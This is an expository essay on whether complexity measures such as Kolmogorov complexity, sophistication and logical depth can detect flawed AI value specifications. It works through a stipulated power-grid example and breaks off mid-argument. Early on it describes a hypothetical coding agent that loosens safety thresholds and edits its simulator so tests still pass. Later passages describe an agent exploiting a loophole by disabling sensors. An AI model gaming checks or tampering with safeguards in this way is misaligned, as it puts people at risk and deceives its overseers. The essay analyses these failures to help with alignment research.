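# Logical depth, effective complexity, sophistication and speed priors as tests of value specifications

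## What it means to score a value specification by its complexity

A value specification is a rule that tells an artificial agent which outcomes count as good. It can be a few lines of code that count completed tasks, a neural network trained on people's choices, or a set of written principles that another program turns into scores. The agent looks for actions whose outcomes score well under the rule, so the rule has to match what its designers wanted, and often it does not. The agent then exploits a loophole or an unintended shortcut to score highly without achieving the goal, which is usually called reward hacking. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likens this to the story of King Midas, whose pursuit of gold killed the people he loved.

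*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so the tests still pass. These changes reduce outages but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

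A designer who spots this can patch the reward. Marklund and colleagues grant that almost any failure can be patched once somebody has identified it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Checking verdicts one at a time also requires a person who already knows the right verdict. A formal score is therefore appealing, because it would take only the rule as input and flag bad rules without an answer key. Some researchers hoped that complexity could serve as this score. If a rule's verdicts all follow from the considerations its designers care about (a natural specification), the rule should have a short description. If somebody has added or cut out arbitrary exceptions (a gerrymandered specification, after electoral districts with contorted borders), each exception should make the description longer. Whether this works depends a good deal on the definition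 of complexity, and there are at least half a dozen candidates.

One precedent for scoring specifications by length is *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025), which defines a formal specification as a program that checks whether another program meets the specification, and its complexity as the length of its shortest implementation. The paper also reports a conjecture that many tasks have no formal description shorter than a million lines of code. The European Union's AI Act, which is far from a formal specification, is already 144 pages long.

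The specifications below apply to cases instead of programs. Each case that an agent may meet gets a 1 for good or a 0 for bad, and these verdicts, written in a fixed order, form a string called the verdict table. The table is cruder than the graded rewards that engineers use, but it gives every measure the same object to score. Two rules that agree on every case have the same table and therefore get the same score, even if they are worded differently.

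A rule and the table of its outputs have nearly the same description length when the list of cases is known and finite. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that prints it, and the complexity of a function as the length of the shortest program that computes it. Adding a loop over the cases turns a program that computes the rule into one that prints the whole table, and adding an instruction to look up the right entry does the reverse.

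### Kolmogorov complexity

The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string and then halts. In symbols, K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }, where |p| is the length of program p and U is the computer that runs it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s.

Grünwald and Vitányi give simple examples in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2008). A string of 10,000 ones has a very short program, a loop that prints "1" 10,000 times. The only part of the program that grows with the string is the count, which takes about 14 bits here. The digits of π look random, but a short program produces them too. A record of fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that contains the whole record and prints it.

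Most strings, like the coin tosses, have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, so less than a fraction 2^−k of the strings can have such a program. Among verdict tables of about a million bits, for example, fewer than one in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the table itself. A table of that length with a program of only a few thousand bits is therefore hardly ever an accident, and in this sense a low score is evidence of a rule behind the verdicts.

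All of these scores presuppose a language in which to write the programs. That language, or the universal computer that runs it, is the reference machine, and changing it changes the scores. The invariance theorem limits the change. For any two universal languages, the scores of every string differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this using a compiler, written in LISP, that translates Java into LISP. Putting the compiler in front of the shortest Java program that prints a string x gives a LISP program for x, so the LISP score exceeds the Java score by at most the length of the compiler. If the compiler takes 50,000 bits (an invented figure), no string's LISP score can exceed its Java score by more than 50,000 bits. A compiler in the other direction bounds the opposite difference. The constant can be arbitrarily large, as *Two-Dimensional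 Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns. Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that a bare statement that some string has complexity b means little, so every bit count below assumes a fixed reference machine.

No program can compute K(x) for every x. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) proves this with a formal version of the Berry paradox, the puzzle about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". Suppose a program M did compute K. Then a second program could apply M to one string after another until it found one with complexity above one million bits, and print that string. If M and the search loop take 10,000 bits, and writing the number one million in a form that marks its own end takes about 41 more, then a program of 10,041 bits prints a string that has no program of a million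 bits or fewer, which is a contradiction. A larger M leads to the same contradiction if one million is replaced with a large enough number, because the number of bits needed to write that number grows only with its logarithm.

A computer can still approximate K(x) from above by running all programs side by side and keeping the shortest one that has printed x so far. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) explains that the halting problem is the obstacle to finding the exact value, because some shorter program may still be running and no general method determines whether it will ever stop. Restricting the search to programs that finish within set limits of time and memory gives a computable number that falls towards K(x) as the limits loosen. For specifications, this means that anyone can prove a table needs at most 2,000 bits by exhibiting a program of that length, but there is no general way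 to certify that nothing shorter exists.

### Two-part descriptions

Kolmogorov complexity gives one number for the whole string. A two-part description divides the string's content into a model, which describes its regularities, and data, which identify the string among all those that fit the model. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) illustrates the division with a biased coin that lands on one side twice as often as on the other. The coin is tossed 1,000 times and the results are recorded as ones and zeros. The model is the number of ones, which takes about 10 bits. The data are the record's position in an ordered list of all 1,000-bit records with that many ones, which takes a little under 920 bits. The total is very likely close to the length of the shortest possible description, and the 10 bits contain all the regularities of the coin.

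The same record can be divided in worse ways. If the model is "any 1,000-bit string", it misses the bias and leaves 1,000 bits of data. If the model contains only this one record, no data are needed and the total is as short as possible, but the model includes all the accidental details of the tosses. A good division therefore has a total near the minimum and a small model compared with other divisions that do. *Meaningful Information* shows that the shortest description can always be written in two parts, as a machine followed by the input on which it prints the string, so the difficulty is in choosing where to divide the description.

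### A running example

The numbers in this example are stipulations, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Nobody has measured them on a real system.

Suppose the operator of a power grid describes every outcome by twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether supply met demand, whether the safety thresholds are at their approved values, and whether an engineer approved the last change. These facts have 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible combinations, so a table with a one-bit verdict for each combination has 1,048,576 bits. We compare four specifications in this setting.

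N is the natural rule, which weighs the considerations the engineers care about. Its shortest program is 2,000 bits long and takes 2^30 steps to print the table, or 1,024 steps per case. P is a proxy, a short rule that agrees with the intended one in ordinary cases and departs from it in others. It might mark an outcome good whenever the log contains no outage. P takes 200 bits and 2^21 steps, or two steps per case. G is N with 100 arbitrary exceptions, made by choosing 100 cases at random and reversing their verdicts. L is N with one loophole, a single bad case that the table marks as good, perhaps one in which the lights stay on because the agent has disabled the sensors.

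The lengths of G and L follow from that of N. Picking out one case among 2^20 takes 20 bits, so L needs about 2,020 bits. Listing 100 cases would take 2,000 bits, but their order does not matter, and a code that exploits this saves about 525 bits. G therefore needs about 1,475 bits more than N, or 3,475 in total. Because the exceptions came from a lottery, they very probably cannot be listed in far fewer bits. G also has an obvious two-part description, with N as the model and the list of exceptions as the data.

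Finally, every table has a program that stores the table and copies it out, which takes about 2^20 bits and 2^20 steps. For N, this program is roughly 1,000 times faster than applying the rule but more than 500 times as long. For P, it is only twice as fast. We assume that the programs in the following table are the only ones worth considering.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps to print the table |
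|---|---|---|
| N, the natural rule | 2,000 | 2^30 |
| P, the short proxy | 200 | 2^21 |
| G, N with 100 arbitrary exceptions | about 3,475 | about 2^30 |
| L, N with one loophole | about 2,020 | about 2^30 |
| Copying out any stored table | about 2^20 | about 2^20 |

Three questions then apply to every measure. Does the score rise when somebody adds arbitrary exceptions, as in G? Does it distinguish the natural rule N from a short proxy like P? Does it reflect the single loophole in L?

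The original hope concerned arbitrary exceptions, which are hard to find by inspection. An auditor who checks 1,000 cases at random has only about a 9% chance of finding any of the hundred exceptions in G. The proxy P poses a different problem. Its only fault is that it is the wrong rule, and because it has no exceptions or other irregularities, a measure built to detect irregularity may not detect that fault at all.

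The share of wrong verdicts in a table is a poor guide to the harm the table can do, because a capable agent doesn't pick cases at random. An agent that did would land on the bad case in L about once in a million tries. A capable agent that finds this case easier to reach than the ones that really are good will choose it every time. Marklund and colleagues make the same point about their own model, in which random or simple behaviour is safe and catastrophe results from competence.

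### Penalty or merit

A complexity measure gives a value specification a score, but whoever uses the measure still has to decide whether a higher score counts for or against the specification.

The penalty comes from statistics. In *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, Shalizi describes how modellers guard against over-fitting, where a model reproduces the chance quirks of its data, by minimising the error on the data plus a penalty for complexity. If a model with one adjustable parameter fits as well as a model with fifty, the usual advice is to choose the simpler one, since it had fewer chances to match the quirks by luck. Shalizi thinks there is something to this advice but that the usual justification for it does not really work. The practice is also hard to carry over to specifications, because the statistician's penalty is used alongside a measure of fit, and a score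 without an answer key has nothing to fit. On its own, a penalty on length favours the rule that marks every case as good, which takes hardly any bits.

The merit view treats complexity as a sign that something went into making an object. Charles Bennett, whom Semenov and colleagues quote, wrote that the human body and the digits of π "contain internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history", unlike a gas or a perfect crystal. Applied to specifications, this view would suggest that a rule reflecting long deliberation should show signs of it, and that a very short rule deserves suspicion. The case for suspicion is stronger if one accepts the thesis of Arbital's *Complexity of value* that no simple rule captures what people want.

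If we measure complexity by program length, treating it as a penalty ranks the four specifications P, N, L, G from best to worst. Treating it as a merit reverses the order, so N comes first in neither ranking.

A theorem by Marklund and colleagues warns against trusting short rules by default, but it leaves open whether complexity should count as a penalty or a merit. Under their conditions, a reward function that is safe in the hands of a very capable agent must carry a prohibitive amount of information about the designer's true preferences. For a coding agent, they suggest perhaps terabytes for each outcome specified, and millions or billions of outcomes, because most will turn out to be unattainable and the agent needs alternatives. A rule that carries so much information must, on average, be at least that long. But the theorem assumes that the true value of one outcome gives no information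 about the value of any other or, in a second version, of any outcome outside the same cluster. A natural specification is close to the reverse of this, since its verdicts all derive from shared considerations.

### The rival measures

Kolmogorov already remarked in his 1965 paper that measuring complexity by program length ignores how hard it is to get from the program to the object. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) clearly states a separate objection, that program length does not distinguish structure from noise. A random string of n bits has complexity of about n, and so does the much longer string that records which programs shorter than n bits eventually halt, even though that string is highly structured. Each of the main alternatives to program length addresses one of these objections.

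Sophistication is the length of the model part alone, minimized over two-part descriptions (a model plus data) that are nearly as short as the object's shortest program. Effective complexity is the length of a description of an object's regularities, leaving out its random features. Logical depth, proposed by Bennett, is the shortest running time among programs that print the object and are nearly as short as the shortest one. Both sophistication and logical depth need a significance level, which is how many bits longer than the shortest program a description may be. Levin complexity, or Kt, is the smallest sum of length and the logarithm of running time among programs that print the object. KT complexity penalizes running time more heavily by adding the running time itself instead of its logarithm. A speed prior is a probability distribution that gives less weight to hypotheses that are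 long or slow to compute.

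## The case for plain description length, and what it misses

All of these alternatives are more complicated than program length, so they are worth using only where program length fails. Program length does catch arbitrary exceptions, which are the fault people originally hoped it would detect.

### What arbitrary exceptions cost

Suppose a lottery picks k of the M cases in a verdict table and somebody reverses the verdicts on those cases. The altered table has an obvious program, which applies the original rule and then consults a list of exceptions. There are (M choose k) possible sets of k cases, so the list needs log₂ (M choose k) bits. For the 100 exceptions in G this comes to

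log₂ (2^20 choose 100) ≈ 100 × 20 − log₂(100!) ≈ 2,000 − 525 = 1,475 bits.

The subtracted term removes the bits that would specify the order of the list, since the same set can be listed in 100! different orders. Each exception therefore adds nearly 15 bits, and G's score is 74% higher than N's, although the two tables agree on 99.99% of cases.

A cleverer encoding is very unlikely to help. There are about 2^1,475 possible sets of exceptions but fewer than 2^1,455 programs shorter than 1,455 bits. So fewer than one set in a million can be printed by a program that saves more than 20 bits, even if the program is given N.

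The score can also be read as a probability. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, defines the algorithmic probability of a string as the chance that a universal computer prints it when given random bits as input. This probability equals 2^−K up to a constant factor, where K is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Random input is thus roughly 2^1,475 times as likely to produce N as to produce G. The hundred exceptions, which spot checks would probably miss, take up more than 40% of G's shortest program.

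But the comparison needs N. Someone who knows only that a table scores 3,475 can't tell whether the last 1,475 bits encode arbitrary exceptions or further considerations that the engineers actually have.

### Short rules that are wrong

The proxy P scores 200. If lower is better, P beats N by 1,800 bits, a wider margin than N's over G. P scores so low because it leaves out most of what the engineers care about.

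Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about the risks of advanced AI, thinks nearly every short goal has this defect. His complexity-of-value thesis holds that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so any simple goal proposed for an AI is, as Arbital puts it, "almost certainly wrong". The evidence starts with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. These don't seem to reduce to one another. Freedom can make people happy, for example, but an agent that maximised happiness alone would have more efficient ways to produce it, such as creating a great many brains set to maximum pleasure.

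Arbital also gives the example of someone trying to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a simulation. Each correction adds something the earlier ones did not imply, so each makes the program longer.

Factual reasoning may be different. According to Arbital, it has a simple core (prefer simple hypotheses, and prefer those that match the evidence), which is why humans, who evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes, could discover general relativity. If values have no such core, a rule like P, which gives the right verdicts on familiar cases, offers little assurance about strange ones.

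Arbital expects that no clever reduction will succeed, based on a counting argument. Most 1,000-byte strings have no shorter description, and fewer than one in 1,024 compresses to 990 bytes. (This bound is very loose. Ten bytes is 80 bits, so the true share is below one in 10^23.) But the argument would be decisive only if human values had been drawn at random, and they weren't. The same counting argument applies to the digits of π, yet a short program generates them.

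Arbital concedes something close to this. A machine with perhaps 100 internal states might pick out human values by re-running evolutionary histories until one produced a species similar to ours. With a two-symbol tape, such a machine takes only about 1,700 bits to write down, which is less than N. Arbital sets it aside because it would need an absurd amount of computation and would create and discard billions of thinking species. The thesis is therefore about specifications that people could feasibly and acceptably use, and Kolmogorov complexity is not quite the right measure for it because it ignores running time.

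If the thesis is right anyway, a designer might reverse the test and distrust any specification that scores too low. This would flag P, but not a padded version of it. P with 125 random exceptions scores about 2,005 bits, almost the same as N, but is no closer to what the engineers want.

A long specification doesn't guarantee a rich outcome either. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* describes an alien with all the values of a typical human plus a desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium". This desire outweighs its other values by orders of magnitude. As long as the goal is out of reach, the alien behaves much like anybody else. But if it passes its values to a superintelligent AI, the future will be very simple, even though its values are at least as complex as ours. The power grid is a smaller example, because every outcome there takes at most 20 bits to describe, however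 long the rule that selects it.

The post draws a more hopeful possibility from this, that only a few human values can always use more resources and a galaxy's worth would easily satisfy the others. A specification containing only those few values could then be much shorter than one containing them all and still secure nearly everything people want. This works only if total value is the sum of the separate values. If an easily satisfied value instead multiplies the others, as the presence of a conscious observer plausibly does, leaving it out could reduce the total to nothing.

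The thesis was challenged in a different way in 2023, after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* distinguishes between a machine understanding what people value, supplying an explicit function that rates outcomes as people would, and caring about those ratings enough to act on them. The post accepts that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) never doubted that a machine could understand human values. But it argues that they expected the explicit function to be hard to get, largely because values are complex, and that GPT-4 is evidence against them. People can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get a legible answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. According to the post, MIRI's position is that getting a machine to care was always the hard part.

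Part of this dispute is about what MIRI used to believe, but the part relevant here depends on what the reference machine already contains. On a bare computer, a program that asks GPT-4 for verdicts has to include GPT-4, which makes it vastly longer than N. On a computer with such a model built in, the program is little more than a question. If "would the engineers approve of this outcome?" took 150 bits (an invented figure) and the answers matched N in every case, N would beat P on description length. The same values can therefore be complex relative to the first computer and simple relative to the second. Arbital's version of the thesis allows for this, because it covers only goals that somebody writes in directly, not indirect ones such as an instruction to learn what people want.

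Requiring the answers to match N in every case is demanding. The post takes ordinary human judgment as its standard and considers anything much higher unreasonable. That may be fair for a model that answers questions, but it is harder to defend for a table that a capable agent searches for its highest-scoring entry. The table can agree with people almost everywhere and still contain one wrong verdict, which the agent finds.

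### A loophole for twenty bits

L has exactly one such verdict. Its program is N's with an added instruction like "if this is case 731,204, answer good". The case number adds 20 bits and the rest of the instruction a few more, which raises the score by about 1%. An auditor would struggle to notice, because nobody can certify that a program is the shortest one for its table. Twenty extra bits in the shortest known program might be a loophole or just clumsy programming.

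A wider loophole can take even fewer bits to describe. Suppose the table marks as good every case in which the safety thresholds are not at their approved values. To add this exception, a program has to name one of the twenty facts and one of its two settings, which takes a little over 5 bits plus the instruction. The exception covers 524,288 cases, half the table. Description length depends on how hard an exception is to specify, so sweeping exceptions often add little to it, whether or not they are dangerous.

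Yudkowsky calls the underlying worry the fragility of value. Arbital suggests that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, for instance because the missing bytes required somebody to be conscious of the happiness. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, compares this to a phone number. Getting nine digits out of ten right leaves an error of only about 3.3 bits, but it does not connect you to someone who is 90% similar to your friend.

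These illustrations don't show how common such cases are. In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2024) states the claim more carefully: a small difference between two sets of values tends to produce a large difference in where they lead, provided that something optimises for each of them extremely hard. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a later response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Carlsmith grants that if an AI pursues slightly wrong long-term goals hard enough, the result is roughly worthless. But he denies that anyone needs to build such an AI. He would aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to deceive its operators, resist shutdown or seize power, and he thinks such a disposition can be somewhat off and still be safe. He compares this to image classifiers, which are reliable enough for practical use even though they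 make mistakes on specially constructed pictures that would fool no human.

If Carlsmith is right, the damage from L depends on which agent uses it. An agent that searches for whatever the table marks as good will disable the sensors, while one with a firm aversion to tampering may never do so. Both agents use the same table, so any score that depends only on the table will be the same for both. Carlsmith acknowledges that his own approach also has a loophole problem, because an AI with some long-term ambitions may find a harmful route that its scruples don't rule out.

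### Grue and the choice of language

All these figures depend on a reference machine, and a different machine can reverse the ranking. The classic illustration comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman and is best known from his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. An object is "grue" if it is green and examined before a chosen future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue. But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colors for emeralds not examined before that date.

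Whether a colour word needs a date in its definition depends on which words a language treats as basic. The obvious complaint against "grue" is that its definition includes a date and that of "green" does not, but this is only true in a language like ours. Imagine people whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if somebody examines them before the date and green otherwise. They would have to define "green" as "grue if somebody examines it before the date, and bleen otherwise".

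The same trick works in the power grid example. Suppose a programming language has a built-in test, "ok", that returns G's verdict on any case. G's program is now a single word. N's program can use the same word followed by a list of 100 corrections, which takes about 1,475 bits. The gap is as large as before, but G's program is now the shorter one.

Some philosophers deny that the two vocabularies are on a par. According to *Proving grue's temporality* (2008), even a native speaker of the grue language must admit that "grue" is the time-relative term, because what matters is the property in the world, not which word a speaker learns first. This view is plausible for colours, but it does little to defend the score, since Kolmogorov complexity depends on a string and a machine, and neither contains information about which properties are natural. Somebody would have to choose a machine whose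 primitives match the natural properties, and to do that for verdicts about good and bad outcomes, they would already need to know a good deal about the answer.

Müller examines whether mathematics could make the choice instead. He starts from an ordinary universal computer and a string s of a million random bits, then defines a second computer that prints s on input 0 and, on input 1 followed by a program, runs that program as the first computer would. The second computer is also universal, but its algorithmic probability for s is over one half, compared with about 2^−1,000,000 on the first. The same construction can rig the machine in favour of one specification. If s is G's verdict table instead, G scores 1 bit and every other specification scores only one bit more than before, which gives P 201, N 2,001 and L about 2,021.

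The rigged computer looks unnatural, and Müller tries to turn that impression into a definition. The rigged computer can emulate the ordinary one after reading one extra bit, but the ordinary one needs all of s to emulate the rigged one. The natural computers may therefore be the ones that other computers can easily emulate. Müller tests this with a random walk among universal computers. At each step, the current computer reads one random bit, and its response to all further input defines the next computer in the walk. If the walk had a stationary distribution, with a fixed long-run share of visits for each computer, those shares would be machine-independent weights, and averaging with them would give every string a machine-independent score.

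He proves that no such distribution exists. He constructs an endless sequence of universal computers, each a slightly modified copy of the one before, such that the walk moves from the i-th to the next with probability 1 − 2^−i. The chance of following the sequence forever is at least (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)…, or about 29%, so the walk may never return. Some restricted families of computers do have a stationary distribution, but then the choice of family is arbitrary. Applying a fixed, computable relabelling to all the outputs of a family that works gives another family that works equally well. One such relabelling swaps the tables of N and G and leaves every other string unchanged, which also swaps their scores.

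Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail, because each will face this ambiguity about how to name things. He proves this only for his own construction, but his argument for all other constructions is persuasive, since any method that treats all computable encodings alike gives no reason to prefer N's name to G's.

Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity can reply that nobody uses rigged computers, and that a fixed constant hardly matters for long enough strings. Müller himself says that this much independence suffices for many applications. But the constant has to be small compared with the differences in score, which here are at most a few thousand bits, even though verdict tables are long. If a compiler between two ordinary languages takes 50,000 bits in each direction, as in the invented Java and LISP example, the invariance theorem allows the gap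 between two scores to shift by up to 100,000 bits, so by itself it guarantees nothing about N and G.

A better defence comes from the counting argument, which holds for each language separately, however strange. Whatever language the auditors fix before the lottery, fewer than one in a million sets of 100 exceptions can have their description shortened by more than 20 bits given N. To give G a short description, somebody has to design the language after seeing the exceptions or be extremely lucky. Ordinary languages should therefore agree closely on how many bits random exceptions take, even if they disagree about the length of N. Excluding contrived languages is common, and the theorem about inferring preferences from behaviour does so with a "reasonable language" condition.

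This defence covers only exceptions that are arbitrary relative to the language. It doesn't apply to the 1,800-bit difference between N and P, which could shrink or reverse in a language with the engineers' own concepts built in. Only experiments can settle the separate question of what is simple for a trained network. The 20-bit margin for the loophole in L is too small to survive a change of language, since 20 bits is less than three characters of plain text at eight bits per character. If one team's specification takes 2,020 bits in one language and another team's takes 2,000 bits in a second language, the difference could easily come from the languages, and the longer specification may be the one without the loophole.

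## Sophistication and effective complexity: counting structure and leaving out noise

Program length counts the bits from the engineers' considerations together with the bits from the lottery. Several researchers, often independently, have proposed counting the structure in an object and leaving out the noise. Their proposals go by many names, and the best known are sophistication and effective complexity.

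In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi objects that Kolmogorov's measure counts every bit in a record of coin tosses as information, although all of it is noise. He contrasts such a record with observations of the planets. A good description of those would give the laws of gravity and their parameter settings, followed by the measurement errors, and only the laws and parameters are meaningful. Kolmogorov drew a related distinction in 1974. He said that lacking a short program makes a string random only in a "negative" sense. It is random in a "positive" sense if it is also a typical outcome of a simple random process, such as tossing a fair coin.

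The computer scientist Moshe Koppel, who developed sophistication with Henri Atlan, gave it a more ambitious reading in *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication* (1987). He describes it as the size of the "projectible" part of a string's shortest description, which formalises "the amount of planning which went into the construction of the string". (Goodman used "projectible" for predicates that support predictions, such as "green" but not "grue".) The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd claim that effective complexity comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by complexity.

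In their talk slides, *The problem of Sophistication*, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans use television to explain the appeal of measuring structure. A simple repeating pattern has very low Kolmogorov complexity and white noise has the highest possible, but nobody would watch either for long. The broadcasts people do watch have faces, dialogue and plot twists, and are only partly predictable. A measure of structure should rank these broadcasts above both the pattern and the noise.

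This might suit value specifications because a rule that people worked out carefully should score high on a measure of planning, and adding random exceptions should not raise the score.

### Kolmogorov's structure function

Kolmogorov's own proposal was a curve. Take all the finite sets of strings that contain a given string x. Each set S has a size |S| and a description length C(S), the length of the shortest program that lists its members and halts. The structure function gives, for each number of bits i, the logarithm of the size of the smallest such set that a program of at most i bits can list:

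h(i) = min { log₂ |S| : x is in S and C(S) ≤ i }.

(C is a version of Kolmogorov complexity in which programs need not mark their own end. It differs from K only by logarithmic terms.)

For G, the curve starts at 1,048,576, because with almost no bits the only set we can describe is the set of all tables of that length. With about 2,000 bits we can describe the set of all tables that differ from N's in exactly 100 cases, and 1,475 more bits pick out G. With 3,475 bits we can describe the set that contains only G, and the curve reaches zero. The proxy P also gives a point on or above the curve. If we also stipulate that P and N disagree on 1% of cases, describing the set of tables that far from P takes little more than 200 bits, but picking out G from this set takes about 85,000 more.

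Two facts constrain the curve, if we ignore logarithmic terms. First, i + h(i) is never less than C(x), because a description of the set plus x's position in it is a program for x. Second, until the curve reaches zero, it falls by at least one bit for every bit added to i, because we can cut a set into 2^k numbered pieces and use k bits to name the piece that contains x. So once the curve touches the line i + h = C(x), it follows that line down to zero. The point where they first touch marks the boundary between structure and noise. If there are no better sets than the ones above, G's curve first touches the line at about 2,000 bits, the length of N.

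### The formal definitions

Sophistication replaces the set with a program p, the model, which turns data d into the string. Antunes and colleagues define it as

soph_c(x) = min |p|, over programs p such that
- U(p, d) halts for every d, and
- for some d, U(p, d) = x and |p| + |d| ≤ C(x) + c.

The number c is the significance level. If c is as large as the string, the model "copy out d" qualifies and sophistication is close to zero. A model that prints x and ignores d qualifies whenever c covers a small fixed overhead, so sophistication then exceeds C(x) by at most a few bits.

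The program p must be total, meaning that it halts on every input. Otherwise, p could be the instruction "run d as a program" and d could be x's shortest program, which would give every string the same tiny sophistication.

Effective complexity uses a probability distribution Q over strings as the model. Its total information is K(Q) + H(Q), where H(Q) = Σ Q(y) log₂ (1/Q(y)) is the Shannon entropy, roughly the average number of bits needed to identify a string drawn from Q. In Antunes and colleagues' version, Q is a good model of x if its total information is within c bits of C(x) and x is a typical draw, meaning that log₂ (1/Q(x)) is at most H(Q) + c. The effective complexity of x is the description length of the simplest good model. For G, we can let Q be the uniform distribution over the tables that differ from N's in 100 cases. Then K(Q) is about 2,000 and H(Q) is about 1,475, which add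 up to G's Kolmogorov complexity.

Antunes and colleagues report that effective complexity, the set version of sophistication and the program version all agree up to terms logarithmic in the length of the string. Converting between sets and distributions is easy. Giving every member of a set the same probability yields a distribution whose entropy is the logarithm of the set's size. Conversely, the strings typical of a distribution Q form a set with at most about 2^(H(Q)+c) members.

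We can usually ignore logarithmic terms in this theory, but our tables have 2^20 bits, and the logarithm of 2^20 is 20. The loophole in L also takes 20 bits to describe, so we can't conclude anything about L from a result that holds "up to logarithmic terms".

### Scores with a restricted class of models

Suppose each model must be the set of all tables that differ from some rule's table in exactly k cases, for some number k. Most people would informally separate a rule from its exceptions in much the same way. The scores below ignore the few bits that specify k. The last row is the padded proxy from the discussion of program length, which is P with 125 random exceptions.

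| Table | Kolmogorov complexity | Model part | Data part |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, the natural rule | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| P, the short proxy | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| G, N with 100 arbitrary exceptions | about 3,475 | about 2,000 | about 1,475 |
| L, N with one loophole | about 2,020 | about 2,000 | about 20 |
| P with 125 arbitrary exceptions | about 2,005 | about 200 | about 1,805 |

The model part is the sophistication, and it is the same for N, G and L. This is the intended result, since the lottery added no structure. But it also means sophistication alone cannot detect gerrymandering, the one fault that program length did detect.

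Sophistication handles the padded proxy better, giving it a score of 200, the same as plain P, because random exceptions don't count. A designer who distrusts very simple rules, as Yudkowsky's complexity of value thesis recommends, could therefore set a minimum sophistication that nobody could meet by adding noise.

The data part is more useful still, because it shows the 1,475 bits of exceptions in G without reference to N. If natural specifications have no arbitrary exceptions, their data part should be close to zero, so a large data part is a warning sign even without a correct specification to compare against. I think this is the best argument for using these measures on specifications, and it depends on both numbers.

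However, some harmful exceptions count as structure rather than noise. The sweeping exception for altered safety thresholds takes so few bits to describe that it goes into the model. A deliberate loophole that follows a pattern also counts as structure.

The size of the model also doesn't show what the model contains. In a 2025 discussion on an online forum, one participant suggested that many AI alignment research agendas share much the same underlying idea, the structure function. The discussion was partly about how to find the same object, such as a diamond, in two different models of the world. Another participant replied that the structure function identifies programs that generate sets of strings but doesn't explain how those programs work internally. Given a long video of dogs, one such program might be an atomic model of physics in which dogs are stable clouds of atoms, and the structure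 function would not help to find those clouds. A specification has the same problem, because a 2,000-bit model might contain the engineers' considerations or those of a company that wants to sell them equipment.

### A model with a clock

The scores in the table depend on allowing only rules with reversed verdicts, whereas the formal definition of sophistication allows any total program.

Let p be the program "run d as a program for 2^31 steps and print its output, or print nothing if it has not finished". p is total because the step limit makes it halt on every input. Suppose p takes 60 bits to write (an invented figure), five of which give the exponent 31. If d is N's own 2,000-bit program, then p prints N's table, and p and d together take 2,060 bits. So N's sophistication is at most 60 at any significance level of 60 bits or more.

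The same p works for G, L and P, whose programs also finish within the time limit. So the model part of every table is at most 60 bits, and the engineers' considerations are now in the data part, along with the random exceptions. The length of the data part no longer serves as a warning either, because it is now 2,000 bits for N.

Bloem and colleagues avoid choosing a time limit for each string. Their model runs a program for a number of steps given by the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any fixed stack of exponentials. The model has a fixed length and works for any string whose shortest program finishes in a remotely reasonable time. They show that on a suitable reference machine, this one model determines the sophistication of every normal string, so none of the dialogue or plot twists in a broadcast would count as structure.

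Antunes and colleagues mention complaints that the best model of a string is sometimes hard to see as a version of it with the noise removed. One proposed remedy is to require that a short total program can compute the model from the string. This requirement doesn't exclude the clock. The set of all tables that 2,000-bit programs print within 2^31 steps has a short description that doesn't depend on N, so a short program can compute it from N.

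A limit on the model's running time is more promising, at least for effective complexity. According to Antunes and colleagues, Gell-Mann and Lloyd suggested that some computable function should bound the time that the program for Q takes. A very generous bound would still allow the clocked program, but a moderate one might exclude it. To turn the clocked program into a distribution, we would feed it random data and see how often each table comes out. The obvious way to compute N's probability is then to run all 2^2,000 programs of that length, which no computer could do. By contrast, computing the probability of a table under "N with 100 random exceptions" only requires applying N's rule to every case and counting the differences. A suitable limit could therefore exclude the clocked program and keep "N with 100 random exceptions", though somebody has to choose the limit. A newer measure,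 epiplexity, limits the observer's computing time for much this reason. A limit doesn't help plain sophistication, since the clocked program takes about as long to print N's table as N's own program does.

### Why high sophistication is out of reach

If some program for x is nearly as short as the shortest one and finishes within a time limit that takes s bits to describe, then the clocked program with that limit models x in about s bits. A string therefore has high sophistication only if all its nearly shortest programs run for longer than any time that a few bits can describe.

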